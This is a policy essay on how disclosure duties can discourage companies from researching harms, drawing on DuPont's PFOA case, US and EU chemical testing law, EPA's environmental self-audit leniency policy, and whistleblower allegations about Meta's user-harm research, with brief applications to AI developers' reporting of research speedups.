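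DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and learned that PFOA could pass from a mother to her fetus. It later found the chemical in local drinking water. DuPont did not report these results to the EPA, which learned of them about twenty years after the blood tests from a lawyer who was suing the company. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA had never obtained a larger civil administrative penalty.

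The case is proof of withholding, because DuPont found something in the blood it tested and did not report it. It also illustrates the incentive that worries Wagner. If DuPont had never drawn the blood, it would have had no results to report and could not have broken section 8(e) by withholding them. It is not known whether other companies drew that lesson and took fewer samples.

The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, searched the EPA's public databases for industry studies of chemicals in people's bodies and found very few. It concluded that companies either weren't doing the research or weren't handing it over.

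### Needing evidence of risk to order a test

Congress wanted more than the information companies already had. The Act declares that those who make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing adequate safety data, and section 4 lets the EPA order tests.

Before 2016, however, the EPA had to justify each order by finding either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment faced substantial exposure to large quantities of it. It also had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. For the risk finding, the agency needed some evidence of danger before it could demand the research that would provide it, so a manufacturer that held no safety data made itself harder to regulate. The exposure finding didn't require any sign of toxicity, but the agency still had to establish how much of the chemical was present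 and who came into contact with it.

The EPA was also slow to order tests. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the agency first considered a voluntary testing programme, then tried to negotiate a consent order, and issued a compulsory rule only if industry would not agree. Wagner notes that by 1989 the agency had complete test data on six chemicals. By 2005 it had required tests of fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews.

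The tests produced useful information. *EPA's Chemical Testing Program*, a 1991 GAO report, states that the EPA had evaluated industry data on 13 chemicals and judged three harmful. Two caused birth defects, and one of those, used mainly in making nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers. The third was highly toxic to fish. At the time of the report, the EPA had not acted to reduce the harm from any of the three.

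EPA staff told The Intercept (2021) that the agency was leaving studies submitted by companies out of its chemical assessments, though the agency replied that it routinely used them. If regulators respond this weakly to reports of risk, a company's main reason to fear testing a chemical is probably that the results could lead to lawsuits.

The National Research Council's 1984 survey gives some idea of what compulsory testing can achieve. Its estimates, which Wagner reproduces, compare ordinary chemicals with products such as drugs and pesticides, which generally need tests and official approval before sale.

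| Type of chemical | No toxicity data | Enough data for at least a partial health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 25% | 36% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 38% | 34% |
| Food additives | 46% | 19% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% | 16% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% | 11% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 76% | 12% |
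| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% | 10% |

These groups differ in more than their testing rules. A company developing a drug or pesticide has to study its effects on living things to find out whether it works. The gaps for drugs and pesticides are also large, partly because older products entered the market before the stricter rules, but the gaps for ordinary chemicals are far worse.

In 1998 the EPA asked companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals produced at more than a million pounds a year, and planned to order tests of any that nobody sponsored. Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* said the first pledges were worth nearly twenty years of progress at the old pace. A decade later, *EPA Doesn't Bother to Collect Chemical Safety Data From Companies* (2008), from SEJ, an association of environmental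 journalists, judged that the programme had produced scant results. Companies had found it easier to pledge data than to deliver them, and the EPA's power to order tests still came from the old section 4.

Congress rewrote that section in an amendment signed on June 22, 2016, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2016) shows the changes line by line. The EPA can now demand tests by issuing an order instead of a full rule. It doesn't first have to find that a chemical may be dangerous when it needs information to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, the agency may require a manufacturer to develop more information if what it has is inadequate to judge a risk.

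The change matters most for new chemicals. Previously, a company could start production if the EPA let the review period run out without acting. Now the agency must reach a decision first, and if it has too little information, it must restrict the chemical until it knows more. To require tests on an older chemical, the EPA still has to select it and explain why the tests are needed. Until then, the manufacturer can keep selling the chemical without them.

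### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register safety data with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. The rule's official heading is "No data, no market". Larger tonnages require more data, and chemicals already on sale had staggered registration deadlines, the last in 2018.

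A chemical company in Europe therefore can't gain by failing to provide safety data. Even if it strongly suspects that a test will go badly, it could lose access to the whole market by not running it. The regulator doesn't need evidence of danger to require the data, and it doesn't have to guess which companies are avoiding bad news, because every company above the threshold must submit the same basic data.

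Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances under REACH, and anyone can look up much of the information online, but its quality is much less impressive. A file can pass the initial check for completeness and still contain poor evidence. Companies may also replace a required test with data on a similar chemical, or argue that the test is unnecessary, and these arguments are sometimes weak. The European Chemicals Agency has found required information missing from most of the files it has examined closely, though this overstates the problem because the agency tends to pick files that look deficient. German government scientists reviewed files for high-volume chemicals more systematically and reported in 2018 that about a third broke the data requirements.

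Companies have generally kept selling while the agency pursued the missing information. In practice, then, they have needed to file a submission to sell, but not a complete one. The rule solved the problem of companies that submit nothing, but regulators still have the slower work of finding out which submissions are any good. A rule that merely required AI developers to file a speedup figure could easily leave regulators with the same problem.

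### Whether companies would test anyway

Chemical companies have their own reasons to test. They want to protect their workers and satisfy large customers, and they know that a jury may punish a company that never tested. The record partly supports this. The 11,000 studies existed before the EPA offered lower penalties, and DuPont tested its workers' blood after section 8(e) took effect.

These reasons are strongest when harm follows quickly. If a solvent burns people's hands, customers complain and the cause is obvious. But cancer may appear twenty years later, when the victim has handled dozens of chemicals and the managers who chose not to test have moved on. The National Research Council also found that chemicals produced in large quantities were no better tested than the rest. If ordinary prudence were enough, one would expect companies to know most about the chemicals they sell most.

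Later evidence supports the same conclusion. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily before submitting them for review. Wagner cites three estimates from 1997 and 1998 of the share of the highest-volume chemicals that lacked basic safety data: 71 per cent from an environmental group, about half from the EPA, and a third from the industry's own trade association. Companies may have had some of the missing studies in their files, as in 1991, but the trade association had good reason to count any study its members could produce.

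So companies do leave slow harms unexamined on a large scale. It is far less certain how much of this is due to the duty to report, because other factors would discourage testing even without that duty. A cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Buyers can't easily check a manufacturer's claim that its product is safe, and competitors selling the same chemical benefit from a good result without paying for it.

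The best evidence that legal incentives matter comes from cases where the law put companies at a disadvantage for not knowing. The EPA generally assumes that any dose of a carcinogen does some harm, and regulates accordingly. A company that offers no evidence is regulated under that assumption, so research can only help it, and Wagner credits the policy with getting industry to fund research on how chemicals cause cancer. Research on Bendectin and breast implants likewise peaked after juries had found against the manufacturers.

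This is an adverse presumption. It led companies to pay for research, but of the kind most likely to clear them. One industry programme studied chloroform, which the EPA had treated as having no safe dose, and reported that higher levels were safe. The finding may well be right, but a company trying to escape a presumption has little reason to fund a study that could confirm it.

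## Environmental self-audits and leniency for firms that look

An adverse presumption penalizes companies for staying ignorant. American regulators have also tried to encourage companies to look for their own violations of environmental law by going easier on those that do.

A company can break that law without realising it. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four plants in Texas. Many companies therefore run environmental audits to check whether their plants comply. An audit helps a company fix its problems, but it also leaves a written record that a regulator or plaintiff can use against the company.

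*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado discovered, during a costly review of its brewery, that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this to the state, which would never have known without the review, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines.

Coors was breaking the law before it audited itself, whereas a knowledge trigger imposes no duty on a company until it has the relevant information. Both situations still give a company the same reason not to look, because the information makes an expensive outcome more likely.

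### Privilege, immunity and the Audit Policy

Companies asked for protection, and by 2000, 21 states had created some form of audit privilege, which keeps the information in an audit from being used as evidence against the company. Some states also offered immunity, which spares a company the penalty for violations it finds and corrects. Colorado was one of the states that passed strong protections.

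The federal government rejected both and offered smaller penalties instead. Its Audit Policy first appeared in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), and the agency issued a revised version in 2000. An EPA penalty usually has two parts. One takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the law, and the other punishes it. EPA drops the punishment entirely if the company meets nine conditions:

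- It found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance programme.
- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days (the 1995 version allowed 10).
- It came forward before an inspector, a whistleblower or a plaintiff was on to the problem.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
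- It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed a similar violation at the same plant in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its plants in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an existing order or agreement.
- It cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75 per cent reduction. In either case EPA will generally not recommend prosecuting the company, though it may still recommend prosecuting individuals. EPA also promises not to ask for audit reports to start investigations.

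The agency can still recover what the company gained. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, gives the example of a plant that neglects to sample its waste for several months, finds the lapse in an audit and reports it. The plant still owes whatever it saved by not sampling, because otherwise a company could profit by breaking the law and then confessing.

By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the totals at about 4,000 organisations and 11,300 facilities by 2006.

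### How fines can discourage looking

Pfaff and Sanchirico work out what fines would lead a company to audit whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost. In their model an audit reveals the harm exactly, and a repair removes it completely.

Suppose a plant does 100 worth of harm. The government has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm if the company has audited the plant, and a 15 per cent chance if it hasn't. (The percentages come from the paper, while the other numbers are illustrative.) With a fine of 333, a company that has audited expects to pay 100, which equals the harm, so it will fix any problem that costs less than 100 to fix. But a company that hasn't audited expects to pay only 50.

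The table compares the benefits of an audit, before subtracting what the audit costs.

| Cost of fixing the problem | Benefit to society | Benefit to the company if the fine is always 333 | Benefit to the company if the fine is 667 without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | −20 | 30 |
| 150 | 0 | −50 | 0 |

If the problem costs 70 to fix, a company facing a single fine of 333 would be better off refusing even a free audit. It would pay 70 to fix the problem if it knew about it, but would expect to pay only 50 if it stayed ignorant. If the problem costs 150, it isn't worth fixing, and the audit only doubles the company's chance of getting caught. The company doesn't know in advance which row applies, so it has to weigh the rows together.

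Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for companies that haven't audited. In this example the fine would be 667, which raises their expected payment to 100 as well. A company then has the same reasons to audit as society does. The lower fine applies to any company that has audited, even if it hasn't fixed or reported what it found.

Lower fines for companies that audit would not have the same effect on their own. If the fine were 167 after an audit and 333 without one, both kinds of company would expect to pay 50, so an audit would no longer add to the expected fine. But companies would fix only the problems that cost less than 50 to fix, even though the harm is 100. To encourage audits without weakening the incentive to fix problems, the regulator has to raise the expected fine for companies that do not audit. The same reasoning supports placing a burden on AI developers that report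 "not measured".

The Audit Policy gives companies a reason to fix the problems they find by making correction a condition of leniency. A company that finds a problem it can't afford to correct doesn't qualify, and it may be worse off for having looked, because knowingly leaving a violation uncorrected can bring a heavier punishment under criminal law.

### Telling who has looked

Regulators often can't see whether a company has carried out an audit, so Pfaff and Sanchirico look for signs of one. The way a regulator discovers a problem is one such sign. Suppose revealing documents give away 70 per cent of the audited companies that the regulator catches, but only 20 per cent of the others. The regulator could charge 1⅓ times the harm when it finds a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't. The expected fine would then equal the harm for both kinds of company. (The paper prints one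 third instead of 1⅓, but the sums don't balance with that figure.)

Prosecutors usually treat incriminating memos as proof that a company knew what it was doing, but under this scheme the company gets a lower fine because the memos show that it looked for problems.

A regulator could also reduce the penalty for problems that companies report themselves. In the model, only companies that have done an audit have anything to report, and they can't lie about what they found. Real companies might report small problems to draw attention away from large ones. The last option is to add a fine for any problem the company would have chosen to fix if it had known about it, which requires the regulator to estimate how much each repair would have cost.

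### What leads companies to disclose

Companies seem to report their own violations partly because they fear getting caught. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions: Self-Policing in the Shadow of the Regulator*, linked disclosure to earlier inspections and enforcement actions. Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors visited them often. However, a comparison of companies found no sign that inspections or enforcement made them more likely to use the policy, although large companies used it more than small ones.

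Stafford found that facilities that disclosed violations were also less likely to be inspected later, and that those with poor records benefited most. The policy doesn't promise this benefit, but it could tempt a badly run plant to disclose a trivial violation.

Most of the disclosed violations were minor. Stafford reports that more than 90 per cent were failures of reporting or recordkeeping, a pattern that gave *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) its title. Companies may have been trying to mislead regulators, but the policy offers a more innocent explanation. EPA waives the punitive part of the penalty but can still recover what the company gained from the violation. Filing a form late saves a company almost nothing, so leniency can remove nearly the whole penalty, whereas a company that has put off buying pollution equipment may still owe a great deal.

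### Whether disclosers improve

Toffel and Short (2008) make the most detailed comparison in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with non-disclosing facilities that were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities, all subject to the Clean Air Act.

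Toffel and Short then looked at accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, among the facilities that had to report them. Regular audits ought to prevent some of these by catching poor maintenance. After disclosing, facilities had 20 per cent fewer such releases than the comparison group would suggest, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17 per cent.

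The improvement came from facilities that already had clean records, where releases fell by 23 per cent. At facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, the estimated fall was 7 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Inspectors visited disclosers with clean records 23 per cent less often, but did not detectably reduce their visits to the others. Stafford found the opposite for hazardous waste, so it isn't clear whether a plant with a poor record can reduce its inspections by disclosing violations.

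Toffel and Short conclude in the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that disclosers also improved their compliance with regulations. The matching makes these results more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it can't rule out that something else changed. A plant that hires a conscientious new manager might disclose an old violation and repair its tanks in the same year, and it would have repaired the tanks even without the Audit Policy.

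Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, studied the effect on all regulated facilities, not just those that disclosed. She followed about 9,500 hazardous waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. Inspectors are more likely to visit facilities they suspect, and the data include only the violations they find, so her model estimates the chances of an inspection and a violation together. She found evidence that the federal and state policies had improved compliance.

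This is somewhat surprising, because Stafford's theory implies that leniency alone can't make companies more careful in the first place. It lowers the expected cost of breaking the law, so some companies that would have complied will find it cheaper to audit themselves and report their violations than to comply. The public can still gain if those companies clean up sooner. Compliance can also rise if regulators spend less time on the companies that police themselves and more on the rest.

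### Whether more companies look

None of these studies observed how many companies began auditing because of the policy. Companies don't have to tell EPA that they have an audit programme, and Stafford notes that no comprehensive data exist on which companies have one. The public record of disclosures is also incomplete. One regional EPA office listed 31 cases on its website, and only seven of them were in the national docket.

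A rise in disclosures could mean that more companies are looking for problems, or equally that companies which had always audited and quietly fixed their problems now report them to collect the discount. EPA's 1991 offer to chemical companies left a similar doubt.

In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than half of the respondents said they would do more environmental audits in exchange for lower penalties, though they had an interest in saying so. More than 90 per cent of the companies that already audited said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did. This suggests that the threat of enforcement was already prompting many audits before the discount existed.

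Toffel and Short's results are perhaps the best indirect evidence that companies that disclosed actually audited themselves. Fewer of their tanks leaked, which would be hard to explain if they had only promised to audit. But the results cover what companies did after disclosing, so they don't show whether the policy persuaded them to look in the first place.

### The case against secrecy

EPA has been one of the strongest critics of audit privilege. An audit report may contain the cause of a violation, the extent of the damage and the steps needed to prevent another. EPA argues that privilege keeps this information from investigators and from people harmed by the pollution. EPA also objects that immunity prevents states from punishing serious violations properly. Federal courts have unanimously refused to recognise an environmental audit privilege in government investigations.

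Supporters can reply that privilege hides nothing if the audit would never have happened without it. If Coors had foreseen the fine and cancelled its review, the public would have learned no more about the ethanol, and the brewery would have kept releasing it. The reply is weaker for companies that would have audited anyway, because privilege then only takes away evidence that the public might otherwise have seen.

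Guerrero and Innes offer some evidence on which group matters more, and it partly favors the supporters. They compared pollution from industries in different states between 1989 and 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. They attribute the reductions to more auditing, and the increases to companies doing less to prevent pollution once they no longer feared a penalty. These findings don't answer the objection that injured people may need the privileged documents to win compensation.

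A narrower privilege could meet part of that objection. EPA's definition of an audit report covers the analysis, conclusions and recommendations, but not the underlying data. An equivalent rule for AI developers would protect a developer's internal memo about its research speedup but let the regulator demand the test scores and computing records behind it.

### Leniency as a remedy

In the inequality used earlier for an AI developer, leniency lowers L, what the developer loses by reporting a crossing. The environmental experience suggests that this is unlikely to be enough without a credible threat of detection. An inspector can find a leaking tank that the company has never audited, so the company has a reason to find it first. A government would find it much harder to discover a research speedup that nobody had calculated, and a developer that expects no one to find out gains little from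 leniency.

Leniency would also help AI developers less because a large speedup isn't an offence. A regulator can waive a fine for a late or mistaken report, as EPA reduced its fines for old chemical studies. But relief from fines won't help a developer that mainly worries a report will bring inspections or delay a release, and a large enough speedup may warrant those measures. EPA likewise excluded violations that cause serious harm from leniency, although by 2000 it had never refused anyone on that ground.

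The Audit Policy's provision for companies auditing several plants may be more useful. EPA will ordinarily extend the reporting deadline if it and the company agree on the timing and scope of the audits before they begin. The agency then knows about the audits, and the company has committed to them before knowing the results. An AI developer that agreed in advance to measure its speedup on a fixed date would find it harder to cancel the study quietly if the results began to look unwelcome.

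## Meta's research on harm to its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran many studies of whether its products made people unhappy, though no law required it to do so or to publish the results. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model test most under these conditions, because they can keep bad results to themselves. A company that expects its research to leak can't count on keeping it secret, so it has much the same reason to avoid testing as a company with a duty to disclose.

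### The leak and the response

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Meta research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had taken from the company. In one study, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they were unhappy with their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

The next day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emailed senior colleagues to ask whether the company should change how it researched social issues. The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico, and Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes it at length. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked "surprisingly well for them". He added that YouTube seemed to be ignoring these issues on purpose.

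Zuckerberg's email was more ambivalent than a 9to5Mac headline, which had him arguing that Meta should do less safety research. He also claimed that Meta deserved praise for studying these problems. Two executives replied in favour of continuing. One of them, Javier Olivan, suggested restricting the work to areas where Meta could already see "some clear degree of correlation" between a problem and the use of its products. Meta's researchers would then have needed evidence of a link before they could study it, much as the EPA, before 2016, often needed evidence of danger before it could order a test.

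Another executive listed options ranging from centralising the research teams to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives chose to centralise. In October, Zuckerberg said publicly that Meta would keep doing research "because it's the right thing to do", and criticised companies that avoid such research in case they find something that others could hold against them.

Six weeks later, Meta's lawyers gave a presentation to researchers in Reality Labs, the virtual reality division. According to The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025), the slides advised researchers to conduct highly sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege, copy lawyers on the emails, and share findings only with people who needed them. According to a legal memo of January 2023, researchers might have to reword the questions in a survey if it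 was likely to elicit "negative experiences or safety concerns". In March 2023 Meta promoted new company-wide approval requirements for research on social issues.

Meta does not dispute that it changed its procedures. It says the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful to product teams, and that there is nothing controversial about lawyers explaining privilege. Cayce Savage, who led research on young people in virtual reality, recalls a different explanation. In her written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), she says research managers told her the new process would protect researchers if their work leaked, and that a lawyer told her it would reduce the risk to Meta.

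### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers went public with complaints they had already filed with Congress and two federal regulators, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025). Four of them alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on young people in virtual reality so that Meta could plausibly deny knowing about the harm. They supplied thousands of pages of documents, but some allegations rest only on their accounts. MyJoyOnline reports that Meta called the central claims at a Senate hearing "nonsense". Meta told the Washington Post that the researchers had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative.

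The best-documented episode involves the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which forbids companies to collect personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. For a service aimed at a general audience, the duty begins when the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's information.

In 2023 a Meta researcher told a company lawyer that parents kept mentioning their children's use of the family headset. The lawyer offered to help him word his questions so that parents wouldn't mention it. She wrote that researchers should "avoid collection of research data" indicating that children under 13 were present, "due to regulatory concerns". The Dalkon Shield memos recorded that research was missing, but the lawyer also recorded the reason.

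Meta says the lawyer was helping the researcher stick to the approved purpose of his study, which did not include information about under-13s. It gives the same explanation for similar advice she gave him a year later. Privacy law is a reason not to gather details about particular children, but it is a poor reason to avoid any sign that children are present, so the message still looks like strategic ignorance.

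Meta's staff knew about the children. An employee posted "We have a child problem and it's probably time to talk about it" in 2017, and a former marketing director says that executives testing a virtual world in 2022 could barely hear one another over high-pitched voices. But the company lacked a research finding. Similarly, engineers at an AI developer would notice that their work was going faster well before anyone had calculated a speedup.

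The other episodes are harder to settle:

- Jason Sattizahn, who researched safety in virtual reality, surveyed headset users and found that 44 per cent had experienced some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. According to Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Meta then removed questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because the answers were too risky for it to know. Meta says that lawyers never edit results and that research leaders decide what a study covers.

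- During an interview in Germany in April 2023, a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn and a colleague say their boss ordered them to delete the recording and the notes. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this, but said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from under-13s without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, answers that the researchers had not questioned the child or recorded anything that identified him, and that his mother had consented.

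- Savage proposed Project Horton, an international survey on how to verify users' ages. Meta approved a budget of $1 million, then cancelled the project in December 2022, after a lawyer had asked for further review. Savage's boss cited the budget. Meta later said that it was already developing parental controls and a request for users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental controls were out before Meta approved the project, and that children can easily give a false date. When Meta did ask, only 41 per cent of users gave the same date as before.

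Meta also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. The whistleblowers did not claim that Meta had stopped such research, and Sattizahn says that they carried out many of the studies themselves. Savage points out that Meta can approve a study and never run it, as happened with Horton. The total also does not show how many studies concerned children or included questions about harm.

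### Project Mercury

Meta began Project Mercury in late 2019 to study how its apps affected well-being, political polarisation and daily social life. Newsio reports that the project was designed to have a random sample of people give up Facebook and Instagram for a month. In early tests with the survey firm Nielsen, people who left Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

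That quotation comes from an internal document that lawyers for American school districts cited in a November 2025 court filing. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) summarises their account, in which Meta called off further work, did not publish the result, and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted it. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that silence would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The quoted result doesn't single out teenage girls, so it does not by itself prove that statement false.

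Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Participants knew they had quit Facebook, and those who already believed it was bad for them would expect to feel better. According to Stone, the study found only that such people did feel better, as other studies had, and this is not evidence of the actual effect of using Facebook. LegalReader quotes him as adding that Mercury was designed in stages, starting with a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome these expectations. He says the study ended because they could not.

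This is much the same as the objection about the media narrative, so the two sides largely agree on the reason Meta gave for stopping but disagree about whether it was sincere. The flaw is real, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit. It would help to know whether Meta also abandoned pilots with similar flaws but results favorable to Meta.

Later research suggests that the Mercury result was in the right direction. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, some of them Meta employees, reported in 2025 on an experiment with about 35,000 users before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported slightly better moods than people who left for one week. The improvement was small, at 0.06 of a standard deviation, and participants' expectations could have affected this experiment too.

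Meta withheld the early result. If Stone's explanation is untrue, Meta's decision to stop before the larger study comes closer to strategic ignorance.

### What courts have decided

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in the District of Columbia held that attorney-client privilege did not protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers on work about harm to teenagers. She found sufficient grounds to believe that the advice was intended to limit Meta's liability. The ruling decided what evidence the District could use in its lawsuit against Meta, not whether Meta had broken the law. Meta called the discussions routine and denied destroying any findings.

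In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law, and imposed $375 million in penalties. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their products had harmed her. Meta disagreed with both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide whether Meta had cut back its research to avoid knowing about harm.

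The school districts' allegations about Mercury come from a brief opposing the companies' attempt to end the districts' case before trial. In a related case brought by state attorneys general, a federal judge refused in 2026 to rule for Meta without a trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* does not decide whether particular statements by Meta were deceptive, because neither side had identified those statements for her.

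The trials give companies a reason to do less research. Lawyers in New Mexico questioned Zuckerberg about one internal study after another, and he played down the significance of many of them, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. The lawyers would have had less to ask about if Meta had never run the studies. Wagner's penalty for knowledge can therefore arise even when no law requires companies to report their findings.

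### Whether exposure reduced the research

Some of Meta's reluctance to look for harm predates Haugen's leak. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts' brief, cites a request in April 2019 for 24 more staff to work on well-being. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, replied that he did not see Instagram funding it "any time soon". In 2020, according to an internal document, Meta's leaders decided not to build software to detect users under 13. Mercury also predates the leak. The plaintiffs chose these documents to damage Meta, but the dates are still evidence against blaming its reluctance entirely on the leak.

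Cost is a plausible reason for Meta's cancellation of Horton. Meta had announced 11,000 layoffs the month before, and Reality Labs was losing billions of dollars a year. But Savage says that Meta was shifting money and staff towards Reality Labs from 2021. Research on children's safety in Meta's virtual reality software began after the leak, though under tight legal control. Savage, who started in 2022, was the first researcher Meta assigned to it.

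Cost can't explain everything the whistleblowers describe. Meta would save almost nothing by removing a question from a survey that is going ahead anyway, or by asking a contractor to show a lawyer its report on a video call before sending it to Meta, a request Savage's team recorded in January 2023. Privacy law might explain a few of these instructions, but fear of exposure would explain all of them, and the lawyers cited regulatory, legal and media risk in their guidance. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that fear of exposure changed what researchers could ask and write down, but only weak evidence that it reduced the total amount of research.

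A list of every study that staff proposed between 2019 and 2024, with its topic, cost, outcome and decision-maker, would do much to distinguish between the explanations. If budgets were responsible, studies of headset comfort and harassment should have declined together, mostly in late 2022, whereas if exposure was responsible, the harassment studies, even the cheap ones, should have fallen behind after September 2021. The list would have to include completed studies and the questions originally proposed, or it would miss any studies that went ahead with the important part removed.

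In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), senators requested some of this information, including every proposal concerning minors that had gone through Meta's "Social Issues Protocol" and the reasons for any rejection. A comparison would also require proposals from before the protocol.

Even a clear result from Meta's case couldn't isolate the effect of a reporting rule, because the company faced leaks, lawsuits and a federal investigation of its treatment of children's data at the same time. The lawyer's message about users under 13 is the exception, because it concerns a specific legal risk.

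### Compulsory assessment in Europe

Companies can voluntarily let outsiders do the research. For its studies of the 2020 election, Meta worked with independent academics and gave up the right to restrict their findings, according to its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). This arrangement led to the publication of a result much like Mercury's. Michael Wagner, who observed the project, judged the work rigorous but called it "independence by permission" in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. METR's measurement of Anthropic's speedup also depended on the company's consent.

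Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram, to assess the risks they pose every year. The assessment must cover harm to minors and to people's mental well-being, so Meta has to assess Facebook's effect on mental health whether or not it has ever run a study like Mercury. Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must pay for an independent audit each year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

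The Commission has been able to act when a risk assessment was missing. In 2024 TikTok did not assess the risks before launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings, and within four months TikTok had agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently.

Poor assessments have been a harder problem, as they were under REACH. Civil society groups that read the first published reports complained that they contained little data on whether safety measures worked and focused more on what users posted than on how the platforms were designed. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the shopping platform Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of examining its own marketplace. In February 2026 it reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok, saying the company had not adequately assessed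 how features such as infinite scrolling could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night.

The Act specifies what an assessment must cover but mostly not how to carry it out, so a platform can discuss mental health at length without surveying its users or running an experiment. The Act also requires assessments only for services above a certain size. Meta had sold about 20 million headsets worldwide by 2023, so its virtual reality services were almost certainly below that threshold.

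The Act also gives outside researchers the right to request publicly accessible data directly from a platform. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data about risks in the EU, so they may analyse records that a platform refuses to analyse itself.

So far, platforms have made even public data hard to get. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdened researchers with procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The system for accessing internal data is too new to have much of a record.

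A platform that does not have the requested data can ask the regulator to amend the request. Researchers might therefore obtain the logs that Meta keeps to run Instagram, but not answers to a question that its lawyers removed from a survey. They also can't order Meta to run an experiment. Allcott and colleagues could pay people to leave Facebook and measure how they felt because Meta had agreed to take part.

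## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bans employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The law gives employers a formula for measuring bias, whereas Europe's Digital Services Act mostly lets platforms choose how to assess their risks. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software. Because the law requires measurement, an employer that uses the software can't comply by staying ignorant of its bias.

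### What employers must measure

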